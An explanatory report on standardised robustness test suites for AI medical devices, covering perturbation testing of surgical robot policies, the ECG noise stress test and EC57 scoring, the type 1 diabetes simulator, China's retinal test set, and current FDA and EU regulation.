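# Standardised robustness test suites for AI medical devices and the uncertainty they leave untested

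## What is a robustness test suite for an AI medical device?

A robustness test suite is a fixed list of disturbances that testers apply to a device to see how much its performance falls. For an AI medical device, meaning a product that uses a trained model to help diagnose or treat patients, the list might include a noisy image, a worn motor, a change of lighting or a command in unfamiliar words. Testers run the device on a set of tasks under ordinary conditions, repeat the tasks with each disturbance, and compare the scores. Because testers use the same list for every device, a manufacturer, hospital or regulator can compare results across devices.

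Each disturbance on the list is a *perturbation*, a specified change that testers deliberately make to what a device senses or does, to its surroundings or to its instructions. A perturbation usually has several *severity levels*, which are numbered steps in its strength. A *test suite* sets the perturbations and their severity levels, along with the tasks, the scoring rules and the number of attempts.

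*Robustness* is the degree to which a device keeps its performance when conditions change. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, adopts a similar definition from an international standard and extends it to uses that nobody anticipated at the start. One of the definitions that Nagy and Haidegger (2022) recommend for surgical robots, in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, is insensitivity to effects that the design did not account for. A test suite cannot list effects that nobody thought of. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, whose worked case is a driverless train, conclude that measuring the overall robustness of an AI system is generally impractical, and that measurement becomes feasible once engineers define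 robustness as resistance to specific conditions. A test suite applies such a definition, so it measures robustness only to the conditions on its list, which is narrower than the word "robustness" suggests.

### A device that answers once and a device that acts

A model that reads chest X-rays is simple to test for robustness. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary*, an educational page from the US medical device regulator with no legal force, describes two such products. One shows a radiologist where an abnormality may be. The other identifies normal X-rays and writes the reports without a radiologist. Both take one image and give one answer, which has no effect on the next image. An engineer can therefore test either product by adding noise to copies of X-rays and counting the extra mistakes.

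A surgical robot that picks up a suture needle is a different sort of device. Han, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *FlowScope*, trained one on a real surgical system, with a suture pad inside a mock abdominal cavity. It runs on a *policy*, a learned rule that turns sensor data and instructions into movements. This policy takes one endoscope image and the robot's position readings and returns 30 small movements covering the next two seconds. Each movement changes the scene in front of the camera, and therefore the policy's next input. This is a *closed loop*, and errors can build up in it. If the gripper lands slightly to one side, it may nudge the needle into a position that appears in none of the training demonstrations, where the next movement is likely to be worse.

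*RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a result from learning theory that gives a rough idea of how fast errors accumulate. When a policy is trained only on fixed recordings, its errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, because the recordings contain little about recovery. Errors grow only linearly for a policy that learned by acting and correcting itself.

The needle robot therefore has to be graded on physical trials rather than a folder of images. A *trial* is one complete attempt at a task under one test condition (robotics papers call it a rollout). Han and colleagues found that prediction error on held-out recordings did not track success on the real robot. In 50 trials of each version, their policy picked up the needle 90% of the time when they had first trained it on video of clinical operations, and 54% of the time when they had not.

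From here on, the running example is a robot of this kind that a surgeon tells, in words, to pick up the needle. Its policy is therefore a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and a written or spoken command and outputs robot movements. Medical versions are at an early stage. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) names two, RoboNurse-VLA for clinical support tasks and EndoVLA for endoscopy. In *SurgVLA-Bench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose models of this type on a needle-picking task in a surgical simulator, and success rates ranged from 0% to 10%. They attribute this to the needle's thin, curved shape, which kept the models from learning how to turn the gripper.

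The example is therefore somewhat ahead of current technology, and the evidence has to come largely from outside surgery. Most recent robustness results for vision-language-action models concern general-purpose robot arms that move everyday objects in a simulator, very often on a set of 40 standard tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. These results show how test suites behave, but not how well a surgical robot would do on one.

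### Where a perturbation can enter

Guo and colleagues sort perturbations by the part of the loop that they disturb, and arrive at four places.

| Place of entry | What the tester changes | Needle example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The signal from the sensors | Motion blur in the endoscope image |
| Action | The movement, after the policy has chosen it | The arm carries out each command a fraction of a second late |
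| Environment | The scene or the forces in it | A second, similar-looking needle lies on the pad |
| Instruction | The wording of the command | "Lift the needle" in place of "pick up the needle" |

Sun and colleagues used both the lookalike objects and the change from "pick up" to "lift" in their surgical simulator. Nagy and Haidegger suggest testing whether the robot can recover after being made to drop what it is holding, another environmental event that is easy to stage in a training exercise.

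The table for the X-ray reader is much shorter. The reader does not move and, in its simplest form, takes no commands, so nearly everything that can go wrong reaches it through the image.

The borders between the four places are partly conventional. Guo and colleagues class a change of lighting as environmental because the lamp is part of the scene. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, apply brightness and shadow to the camera image and class both as vision. They use five groups because they separate the robot's measurements of its own position from its camera images. This separation would be useful in surgery because, as Han and colleagues point out, calibration errors can make the instrument positions a surgical robot reports differ from where the instruments appear in the image.

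Every perturbation has to leave the task unchanged. Changing the instruction to "Lift the needle" is a fair test because the robot should still pick up the needle, whereas "Lift the gauze" would be a new task in which picking up the needle would be wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the original goal and success check in every perturbed trial. They apply one perturbation at a time so that they can trace a loss of success to its source.

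### Why a good ordinary score does not settle the matter

A device's *clean performance* is its score on the same tasks without perturbation. Its *retention ratio* is its score under perturbation divided by its clean performance.

Two of the seven models that Chen and colleagues tested, GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA, each completed 95.00% of the simulated tasks under clean conditions. Under perturbation, GR00T-N1.7 completed 57.38% and AVA-VLA completed 49.67%, giving retention ratios of 60.4% and 52.3%. A third model, CogACT, completed slightly fewer tasks than AVA-VLA under clean conditions (94.00%) but more under perturbation (58.33%). A buyer who ranked these models by clean performance would have placed AVA-VLA above CogACT, which is the wrong order for any setting that resembled the perturbed tests.

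Clean tests usually resemble the training data, so a model can do well on them by relying on features that happen to be constant there, such as the camera angle or the brightness of the lamp. The clean score does not reveal this dependence, which becomes a problem under *distribution shift*, a difference between the data that developers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. The FDA glossary lists ordinary medical causes, including differences in practice between hospitals and changes in patient populations, disease trends and data collection methods. A perturbation is a small distribution shift that testers make on purpose and can repeat. Nagy and Haidegger quote a definition under which a system may be correct without being robust.

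The retention ratio should be read alongside clean performance, however. In the study by Sun and colleagues, the best success rate for picking up a needle was 10%, or five successes in 50 trials. If a perturbation had cut the successes to four, the retention ratio would have been 80%, even though the robot rarely picked up the needle under either condition.

### Robustness as an average over a set

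Guo and colleagues define robustness for these models with a formula. Write $\pi$ for the policy and $\psi$ for the instruction. Write $\Omega$ for the set of possible disturbances, made up of four subsets for observations, actions, environments and instructions, and $\omega$ for a single disturbance from that set. Then

$$J(\pi,\psi)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big[V(\pi,\psi,\omega)\big],\qquad\text{where}\quad V(\pi,\psi,\omega)=\mathbb{E}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\dots\big]$$

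The sum in $V$ is the total reward from one trial, where $r_0$, $r_1$ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ marks an average. The inner average, in $V$, is over starting positions and any randomness in the trial, with the disturbance held fixed. The outer average is over the disturbances.

For the needle robot this becomes much simpler. Let the reward be 1 if the robot picks up the needle and 0 if it fails, and ignore the discount $\gamma$. The inner part is then just the probability of success under one disturbance. With a finite list of $n$ perturbations, success probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ that add up to 1, robustness is

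$$R(\pi)=w_1p_1+w_2p_2+\dots+w_np_n$$

The second version shows more clearly that somebody has to decide how much each member of $\Omega$ counts, since a set doesn't specify weights. The score depends on those weights and on what somebody chose to include in $\Omega$.

An invented example shows how much the choice of perturbations can change a robot's score. Suppose the needle robot succeeds in 90% of clean trials, 80% with a blurred image, 30% with delayed movements, 70% with a second needle on the pad and 85% with a reworded command. Its average across the four perturbations is 66%. If the suite instead contains five image perturbations of similar difficulty and one of each other kind, the same robot scores 73%. Dropping the delay from the original four raises its score to 78%.

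Real suites involve the same choice. Chen and colleagues give each of their 22 perturbation types equal weight. Ten of these concern vision and only two concern the environment, so vision counts five times as much as the environment. Giving the five groups equal weight instead would raise the average retention ratio across their seven models only slightly, from about 58% to about 60%. The choice of severity can matter much more. One of their models, π0.5, retained 67.0% of its clean performance under mild motion blur, 35.6% under medium blur and 0.5% under strong blur, so a suite that tested only mild blur would have made it look far more robust.

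Results differ even on which part of a robot is weakest. Guo and colleagues found action the most fragile of the four places where they introduced perturbations. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), another perturbed version of the LIBERO tasks, found models most sensitive to changes in camera viewpoint and the robot's starting position. Chen and colleagues found that action perturbations did less damage on average than those to vision, language or position sensing. The three studies tested different selections of models, which may explain part of the disagreement. Their lists of perturbations also differ, so a robustness score means little without the list used to produce it. For example, Guo and colleagues tested action with noise, bias, flips and spikes, while Chen and colleagues used noise, delays and dropped commands.

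Equal weights are convenient, but a hospital would want weights that reflect how often each disturbance occurs in its operating rooms and how much harm it causes. NIST likewise advises that measurement should account for the fact that some types of failure cause more harm than others.

### Averages, worst cases and hostile disturbances

An average can look tolerable while one of its members is a disaster. OpenVLA-OFT, another model in the study by Chen and colleagues, retained 52.6% of its clean performance over the whole suite and 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting extra content. For a surgical robot the second figure may be the more important one. *Worst-case robustness* replaces the average with the minimum:

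$$R_{\text{worst}}(\pi)=\min_{\omega\in\Omega}\,p(\omega)$$

The hypothetical needle robot would score 30% on this measure, which is its result with delayed movements, regardless of the weights. The minimum still depends on which disturbances are in the set. In practice, it also depends on a limit to the size of each disturbance, because any robot will fail if the disturbance is large enough.

Disturbances also differ in where they come from. *Natural* ones, like sensor noise or a worn actuator, arise without anyone intending them. With *adversarial* ones, someone studies the policy and deliberately picks the change that will harm it most. Guo and colleagues do this for robot movements, though their aim is to train a sturdier policy rather than to attack one. They cap the size of the change, then use the model's own gradients to search for the change that raises its training error the most.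 They use training error as a proxy for failure because success is hard to measure at a single step. Random noise of the same size would seldom be as damaging, so a robot can pass a test with natural noise and still be vulnerable to an attack.

A suite can apply the same natural disturbance, such as a given amount of blur, to every device. A gradient search for adversarial disturbances produces a new one for each policy, so a suite can fix only the search method and the size limit. NIST also separates the two, placing robustness under validity and adversarial examples among security concerns. The suites discussed here deal mainly with natural disturbances.

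### From a score to a pass

How well a device must perform depends on its *intended use*, which is the purpose, patients, users and setting for which a regulator has authorised it. The international definition of validation, quoted by NIST, refers to the requirements of a specific intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues use weather as an example. Fog and heavy rain belong in the tests for a driverless train, but generally not in those for a vehicle that stays inside a factory. By the same reasoning, a suite for the needle robot should contain whatever commonly obscures an endoscope's view.

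To decide whether a device passes, testers also need an *acceptance criterion*, a minimum score set before testing. Schnitzer and colleagues want each such requirement to have a true-or-false answer. They also warn that a firm threshold for one component can create false confidence about the whole system. For example, an AI that reads X-rays might meet its threshold for image noise and still do harm if radiologists act on its mistakes. They would therefore have safety, AI and domain experts judge the evidence together.

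A published list also lets developers prepare for the specific items on it. An independent evaluator can guard against this with a *sequestered test set*, which is test data that only the evaluator uses and developers never see.

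## Which fixed test sets have medical device regulators already relied on?

Regulators have relied to different degrees on fixed tests for heart-rhythm monitoring software, insulin-dosing algorithms and software that grades retinal photographs. Makers of heart monitors have cited results on shared recordings in FDA filings, and the FDA accepted a diabetes simulator in place of animal trials. In China, a national laboratory has built a test set for retinal software and tried it on five products, which is weaker evidence that regulators rely on it. Of the three, only the heart-rhythm test applies one perturbation at a series of numbered severity levels.

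### Heart-rhythm software

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Each beat produces a sharp spike called the QRS complex. Monitoring software has to find every spike and decide whether the beat was normal. When the patient moves, the electrodes move too, and the resulting jolts in the signal can look like abnormal beats.

Ordinary ECG recordings are a poor way to measure how much noise affects the software that analyses them. PhysioNet's *Noise stress testing*, a page from the research archive that distributes the test, gives two reasons. No collection is large enough to contain every combination of heart rhythm and noise, and when software makes a mistake on a noisy recording, nobody can tell whether it would have made the same mistake on a clean one. In 1984, Moody, Muldrow and Mark proposed avoiding both problems by recording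 noise separately and adding it to clean ECGs in measured amounts.

PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database* describes the recordings, and PhysioNet's *nst*, the manual for the program that mixes them, gives the procedure:

1. Physically active volunteers wore standard electrodes on their limbs, in positions where the heart's signal did not show. From these recordings the developers assembled three half-hour noise records. One contains mainly baseline wander, a slow drift that comes from movement of the person or the leads. Another contains mainly muscle noise, and the last contains electrode-motion noise, with some of the other two mixed in.
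2. The tester picks a clean ECG, ideally one that the software already analyses without error, so that any new mistake must come from the noise.
3. The program measures the height of the first 300 normal QRS complexes from lowest to highest point, drops the largest and smallest 5%, and averages the rest. It squares this average and divides by 8 to get the signal power, $S$.
4. It cuts the first 300 seconds of noise into one-second pieces and measures how far each piece strays from its own mean, as a root-mean-square value. It trims and averages these values in the same way and squares the result to get the noise power, $N$.
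5. It multiplies the noise by a gain, $a$, and adds it to the ECG. The first five minutes stay clean, and after that two noisy minutes alternate with two clean ones.

The unusual definition of $S$ avoids average power over the whole ECG, which would rise with the patient's heart rate even though heart rate has little to do with how easily a detector can find each spike. Measuring noise in one-second pieces gives less weight to slow drift, which is common but seldom affects detectors.

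The tester chooses the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, and the program solves for the gain:

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{S}{a^2N}$$

Suppose the QRS complexes average 2 millivolts in height, so that $S=2^2/8=0.5$, and the raw noise has a root-mean-square size of 0.25 millivolts, so that $N=0.0625$. Without scaling, the signal-to-noise ratio is $10\log_{10}8$, or about 9 dB. For a 6 dB test, $a^2$ must equal $8/10^{0.6}\approx2.01$, so the gain is about 1.42. For a −6 dB test, the gain is about 5.64, which raises the noise to a root-mean-square size of 1.41 millivolts and about four times the power of the signal.

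The database contains 12 ready-made test records, at signal-to-noise ratios of 24, 18, 12, 6, 0 and −6 dB. Each step down doubles the noise amplitude. All 12 come from two clean recordings and use electrode-motion noise, which is the hardest to filter out. A tester who wants pure baseline wander or muscle noise has to make new records with the program.

The noisy ECGs needed no new annotation because they reuse the marks experts had already made for every beat in the two clean ECGs. The correct answers are therefore known even when the noise is too severe for a cardiologist to read the trace.

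### How testers score beat detection

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, set out the scoring in a standard known as EC57. Its 1998 edition, AAMI's *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement* (1998), requires anyone testing beat detection to use the 12 noisy records and two larger collections, of 80 and 48 patient recordings. The software gets the first five minutes of each record as a learning period. After that, each beat it reports counts as correct if it can be paired with an expert's mark no more than 150 milliseconds away. Testers then calculate two scores:

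$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\text{positive predictivity}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

$TP$ is the number of correct detections, $FN$ the number of missed beats and $FP$ the number of false detections. If a record contains 2,000 beats and the software reports 2,200, of which 1,900 match, its sensitivity is 95% and its positive predictivity is about 86%. There is no score for correctly reporting no beat, because moments without a beat can't be counted.

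AAMI's rules also prevent some easy ways of making a product look better than it is. Testers must report every record separately, except for a few with pacemaker beats that some systems may leave out, and no person may intervene during the analysis. Testers must also use the whole test period, but only about half of that period contains noise in the noisy records. A detector that found every beat in the clean stretches and 80% in the noisy ones would therefore have a reported sensitivity of about 90%. The clean stretches are included to show how quickly a detector recovers, but readers can't tell from a single figure for the record how quickly it recovered or how far its sensitivity fell during the noise.

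### How far the FDA relies on it

The legal chain in the United States is indirect. *21 C.F.R. § 870.1025* (2003) puts arrhythmia detectors in the middle of three risk classes and makes one guidance document their special control, an extra requirement for that type of device. That document, FDA's *Class II Special Controls Guidance Document*, has sections on performance testing and the format of test reports. In one filing, as summarised by the medical software consultancy Innolitics, the maker of the ViSi Mobile patient monitor reported validating its basic rhythm analysis on four databases, including the noise stress records, as the 2012 edition of the EC57 standard prescribes. The maker reported a sensitivity comparable to that of a similar device already on the market.

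The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for ambulatory recorders, which patients wear during daily activities, is IEC 60601-2-47. It covers systems that analyse the ECG continuously, among other products, and its requirements take priority over those of the general standard for medical electrical equipment (IEC, 2012). AAMI (2012) adopted it as an American standard and reaffirmed it in 2016. An older US standard for the same recorders, EC38, already required manufacturers to report results on the noisy records.

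The standards committees fixed the test and the scoring method, but neither EC38 nor EC57 sets a pass mark for those records. AAMI states that EC57 is "not a performance standard" because a clinician has to review the output of these devices anyway. The performance a device needs then depends on how much checking the clinician is willing to do.

### What the noise stress test leaves out

Critics of the test object that not all noise is additive. If an electrode comes loose, for example, the heart's signal shrinks or disappears, which added noise cannot reproduce. They also doubt that noise from the limbs matches noise at the chest. PhysioNet concedes both points in principle, but replies that most troublesome noise is additive and that limb and chest noise show no obvious difference in their signals or frequency content. This reply is reasonable for the equipment that made the recordings,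 but newer devices may pick up noise differently. *A method to extract realistic artifacts from electrocardiogram recordings* addresses this by subtracting a typical beat from a noisy recording, which leaves that device's noise for use in later tests.

AAMI itself lists larger gaps in the databases, which under-represent patients with pacemakers, rhythm disturbances that start outside the ventricles, and the artifacts of everyday clinical recordings. AAMI therefore calls the results "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". PhysioNet adds that the results are especially unreliable when developers have used the same recordings to build their software.

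The severity labels in the first edition were wrong. PhysioNet acknowledges that the developers had not calculated the signal-to-noise ratios as its documentation stated. Recalculation showed that the two channels of a single record differed by more than 5 dB, nearly a full step on the present scale. Anyone who compared products across editions by the stated ratio would have compared tests of different difficulty.

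### Insulin dosing and the simulated patient

An insulin controller can't be tested on recordings. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, so an automated system replaces it by reading a glucose sensor, calculating a dose and sending it to a pump. This is a closed loop, as with the needle robot, and a recording shows only what happened after the doses the patient actually received.

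Researchers at the universities of Virginia and Padua built a simulator instead. The first version contained 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Each is represented by a set of numbers, such as how strongly insulin lowers that patient's glucose, in a mathematical model of glucose and insulin. The developers drew these numbers from distributions meant to span the variation among real patients. At every step, the simulator calculates the patient's glucose and adds an error to produce the sensor reading. The controller responds with a dose, a model of the pump delivers it, and the simulator calculates the next glucose level.

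The sensor errors are the part closest to a perturbation. The developers modelled the errors of three glucose monitors then in use, so a controller had to cope with the kinds of errors those products made. They also modelled two insulin pumps.

Cobelli (2022), one of the simulator's developers, writes that the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials on January 18, 2008. On April 17 of that year, the Virginia group received approval for a clinical trial based on simulation alone, and an approval in Padua followed in May. Cobelli also describes a research consortium in which the Jaeb Center, an independent trials organisation, held a full copy of the simulator, and an investigator's controller went through virtual trials with a yes-or-no result.

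The FDA relied on simulated results in place of a type of evidence it would otherwise have wanted. But a pass only let researchers begin trials in people, which were still needed before a product could reach the market. The FDA also accepted simulated results only for certain insulin treatments.

Insulin dosing suited simulation unusually well. The controller receives a glucose reading and returns a dose, doctors broadly agree on which glucose levels are dangerous, and decades of physiological research had produced equations linking doses to glucose levels. However, *The University of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* reports that low-glucose events were much more frequent in real closed-loop trials than in those simulated with the first version. Low glucose is the main danger of giving too much insulin, so a controller could look safer in the simulator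 than it was. Visentin notes in a doctoral thesis that the developers had fitted the original model to measurements from 204 healthy people, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

A 2013 update changed how the model behaves at low glucose and added the hormones with which the body fights a fall. Later work filled other gaps:

- *Circadian variability of insulin sensitivity* reports a study that gave 20 patients the same meal at breakfast, lunch and dinner. The researchers found seven daily patterns in how strongly insulin worked, estimated how common each was, and gave each virtual patient a sensitivity that changes through the day.
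- Vettoretti surrounded the simulator with models of how patients make treatment decisions, and of newer devices, including two finger-prick meters and a more recent continuous sensor.

These additions came from trials and measurements in people. Testing more controllers on the original 300 virtual patients would not have revealed that glucose fell too low more often in real patients, because all 300 shared the same faulty description of low glucose.

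Erlbeck complains instead that users of the commercial version cannot see how it works, which limits its value for research. A group in Trondheim therefore wrote its own simulator. Hiding a simulator's workings makes it harder for developers to exploit the test, but also harder for outsiders to find errors like the one at low glucose.

### China's test set for retinal photographs

The National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, the laboratory that tests products for China's regulator, built a test set for software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The software grades photographs of the eye to decide which patients need a specialist. *Development and Application of a Standardized Testset* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the test set contains 6,327 photographs from 11 hospitals in 10 provinces, taken with more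 than 13 camera models.

The photographs are a sequestered test set. The laboratory stores them on its own servers, separate from the software under test, and runs the tests on a closed local network. The testers feed the photographs to each product and compare its answers with the reference labels, without examining the product's design or training data. The main score measures whether the software separates patients who need referral from those who do not.

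Forty-seven ophthalmologists sat an entrance exam to grade photographs for the reference labels, and 15 passed. Three of those 15 graded each photograph independently, and senior graders reviewed every disagreement plus a sample of the unanimous results. For about 27% of the photographs, the final label followed a minority view from the first round. The hospitals' original labels matched the final ones only 62% of the time. If the laboratory had used the hospitals' labels, it would have marked much correct software output as wrong.

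Across the five products tested, sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86%. Specificity, the share of patients not needing referral whom the software correctly identified, ranged from 73% to 89%. All five were weak at detecting moderate retinopathy, the mildest stage that calls for referral, and caught 64% to 75% of cases.

The ranking depends on the mix of photographs. About 41% of them show other eye diseases, which Wang and colleagues included because such patients turn up in practice. On the full set, the fourth product had a specificity of 80% and the fifth 73%. Without the photographs of other diseases, the published counts give 87% for the fourth and 88% for the fifth, so their order reverses.

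Most of the test set measures ordinary accuracy. The part closest to a robustness test is a group of 355 photographs that were too dark, out of focus, badly positioned or taken through a dirty lens, and so could not be graded. These defects are real but have no severity levels. Wang and colleagues counted "no referral" as the correct answer for these photographs, and the products gave that answer between 44% and 81% of the time. This scoring rule is questionable because a clinic that receives an unreadable photograph would normally take another or send the patient to a specialist, yet software that recommended referral would be marked wrong.

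Wang and colleagues note that the set also has few cases of mild retinopathy, no photographs from community clinics, and few from the handheld cameras such clinics often use. They present the exercise as a technical demonstration that could inform standards, so it shows that a national laboratory can run such a test but not that any approval has depended on one.

The related Chinese standards mostly concern data quality. *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets* describes YY/T 1833, a series for AI medical devices in which one part defines 17 quality characteristics for datasets and another covers traceability. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China's National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) asks for robustness tests on rare cases and on deliberately altered data only "if applicable", and less strictly than it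 asks for other evidence.

### Would the same approach work for a surgical robot?

A surgical robot that takes spoken commands meets only some of the conditions that made these tests workable. Picking up a needle is a narrow task, and an observer can see whether the robot has done it. But spoken commands vary more than the voltage an ECG detector receives or the glucose reading an insulin controller receives, because a surgeon can phrase a request in any number of ways or ask for something the designers never considered. A manufacturer could make testing much easier by restricting the robot to a short list of commands, but that would remove much of the reason for using a model that understands language.

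Some sources of noise are familiar enough that testers could apply the ECG method directly. For example, they could record an operating room when nobody is speaking and add that sound to clean recordings of commands at fixed signal-to-noise ratios. Vision is harder because smoke or blood on the lens hides part of the scene instead of adding to it. Changes of wording have no obvious equivalent of the decibel. "Grab the needle" and "retrieve the suture needle" both differ from the original command, but it isn't clear which differs more or by how much.

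People also agree less on the right answer as the perturbations get stronger. Noise on an ECG never changes when the heart beat, so the expert's marks stay valid at any severity. But if smoke completely hides the needle, the robot should probably stop, and if a command is ambiguous, it should ask. A suite that counted only successful pickups would record both responses as failures and reward a robot that guessed. Testers faced the same problem with the unreadable retinal photographs and had to settle it by convention.

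The insulin simulator is a better precedent than either set of recordings because the robot works in a closed loop, but it is not a very encouraging one. A surgical simulator would have to reproduce how a curved needle slips in a gripper, how tissue stretches and what the camera sees. The insulin simulator had a much simpler job and was backed by a large body of human data, but its developers still had to correct it after trials in patients.

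Errors that occur without any perturbation are a further obstacle. The ECG method works best on recordings that the software analyses perfectly before noise is added, because testers can then attribute every new error to the noise. The better version of the robot that Han and colleagues trained still missed the needle in one clean trial out of ten. When such a robot fails under perturbation, a single trial can't show whether the perturbation caused the failure, so testers have to compare failure rates with and without the perturbation over many trials.

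The robot also lacks the safeguard that allowed EC57 to do without a pass mark, which is that a clinician can look at a doubtful ECG and overrule the software before acting on it. A surgeon watching closely may be able to stop a robot partway through a movement, but cannot review the movement before it begins. A test suite for such a robot would therefore need an acceptance criterion, and the ECG standards do not show how to set one.

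## What do regulators and standards ask of AI devices now?

Neither the FDA nor the EU has adopted a single test suite that covers a device's sensing, movements, surroundings and commands. Both legally require manufacturers to show that their devices work, but largely let them choose the perturbations and pass marks. In autumn 2026, the FDA's more specific advice on AI software and surgical robots was still in draft, and its ideas about generative AI were only under discussion. An EU law requires AI systems to be robust, but the requirement does not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

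### Law, guidance and drafts in the United States

FDA regulations are law. Guidance documents, even final ones, make recommendations that do not bind manufacturers, but companies have good reason to follow them because the FDA reviews their applications. The FDA publishes discussion papers only to gather opinions. The ECG test is unusual because a regulation supports it, though only indirectly.

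The binding rules that apply to most devices are much more general. Under the Quality Management System Regulation, manufacturers have to verify and validate their designs. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) says that acceptance criteria should come from the design inputs, the written requirements for the device. For the needle robot, a requirement might be to pick up the needle in 95% of trials with a given amount of smoke in view. If the manufacturer never writes a requirement about smoke, this process produces no smoke test. An FDA reviewer could still ask for one, but the regulation doesn't specify a severity level or a pass mark.

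The FDA's main guidance on AI-enabled device software has been a draft since January 2025 and is labelled "Draft – Not for Implementation". It covers how to manage such software over a product's whole life and what to include in a marketing application. *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that trade associations asked for changes within months. They objected that the FDA had written the guidance with complex AI devices in mind and neglected simpler ones, and they wanted advice that varied with the type of device.

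Progress since then has been slow. The FDA planned to finish this guidance in fiscal year 2026 only if resources allowed, according to MedTech Dive. The guidance moved up to the agency's list of top priorities for fiscal 2027, published in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the list also includes final guidance on surgical robots and a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

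Some FDA pages now use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". Executive Order 14434 changed the term for federal agencies, and both versions may appear during the transition. The new term does not indicate how capable a device is.

### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026 the FDA released draft guidance on what companies should submit before marketing a robotically assisted surgical device. A year earlier, the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had listed the topic as still in development. Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an insurer's blog post, describes the draft as apparently the first formal guidance on these machines from the FDA's device centre, although surgeons in the United States first used one in 1992.

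Kelly (2026), in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*, lists the main topics of the 50-page document, which include system stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity and clinical data. Several of these correspond to places where a perturbation can enter. Latency, the delay between a command and the resulting movement, concerns action, and visualisation concerns observation. Kelly's list does not include the wording of commands, which makes sense for machines that surgeons steer with their hands.

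An engineer can measure latency by timing the delay on a bench and comparing it with a limit, but testing robustness to latency means lengthening the delay in steps and counting how many tasks still succeed. The bench measurement may give a reviewer most of the information that matters about a robot that copies a surgeon's hand movements, since the surgeon can see the lag and slow down. The needle robot chooses its own movements, so it compensates for lag only if its policy has learned to.

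The draft may not cover the needle robot. According to Medmarc, the FDA limited the draft to systems under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excluded autonomous robots and robots that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, but noted that some of the recommendations may be relevant to both. The needle robot seems both supervised and autonomous, because a surgeon stands nearby and gives the order but the policy selects every movement.

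The FDA recommends both clinical and non-clinical testing for the robots it does cover. *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to address animal testing and the evaluation of simulations in the non-clinical part. The groups also asked for limits on the cybersecurity requirements and for consistency with the FDA's other guidance.

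The question about simulation could matter a great deal for robustness suites, because most perturbation tests of vision-language-action models have taken place in simulators. There, an engineer can repeat exactly the same delay or change of lighting hundreds of times, which no animal study could do. But a simulator can make a device look safer than it is, as the first insulin simulator did with low glucose. Unless the FDA explains when it will accept simulated results, a manufacturer can't know how much of a suite it would have to repeat on physical equipment.

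### The workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA scheduled a separate public workshop for December 2–3, 2026, on the robots that the draft leaves out. FDA's *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026) describes the event as a forum where manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and others can share their experience and views. Medmarc lists the topics as terminology, key technical considerations, probable benefits and risks, and considerations for future policy, including policy for products still in development.

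A workshop like this informs the FDA but cannot create a requirement. Its topics include terminology, which also suggests that the work is at an early stage. Before anyone can write a test suite for autonomous surgical robots, they have to agree on which robots are autonomous, and the needle robot shows that this isn't obvious.

Development is continuing while the question remains open. In August 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, another part of the US health department, announced that it would provide up to $175.3 million over five years for autonomous surgical robots, including robots that treat strokes from inside blood vessels.

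### Why the FDA doubts that it can sample the inputs

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new content such as text, images or audio. The FDA (2026) invited comments until October 19. Lenz counts 26 questions in the paper, on topics from risk assessment to agentic systems, which carry out a series of steps on their own. The paper has no regulatory force. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the FDA did not intend the paper as a statement of the evidence it expects in future applications.

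The paper nevertheless makes an argument that applies directly to fixed test suites. The FDA says evaluators of traditional software have relied on extensive testing across a representative sample of inputs and outputs. This suits software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that with generative AI, the range "may be too large for such testing to be practical".

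Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the features of these devices that the FDA considers relevant to regulating them. The devices can accept open-ended inputs, perform several sub-tasks and give different outputs to similar inputs. They can also change over time, as developers alter the underlying model, the prompts, the safeguards or the user interface. Many run on another company's general-purpose model, and the device manufacturer may know little about how that company trained it.

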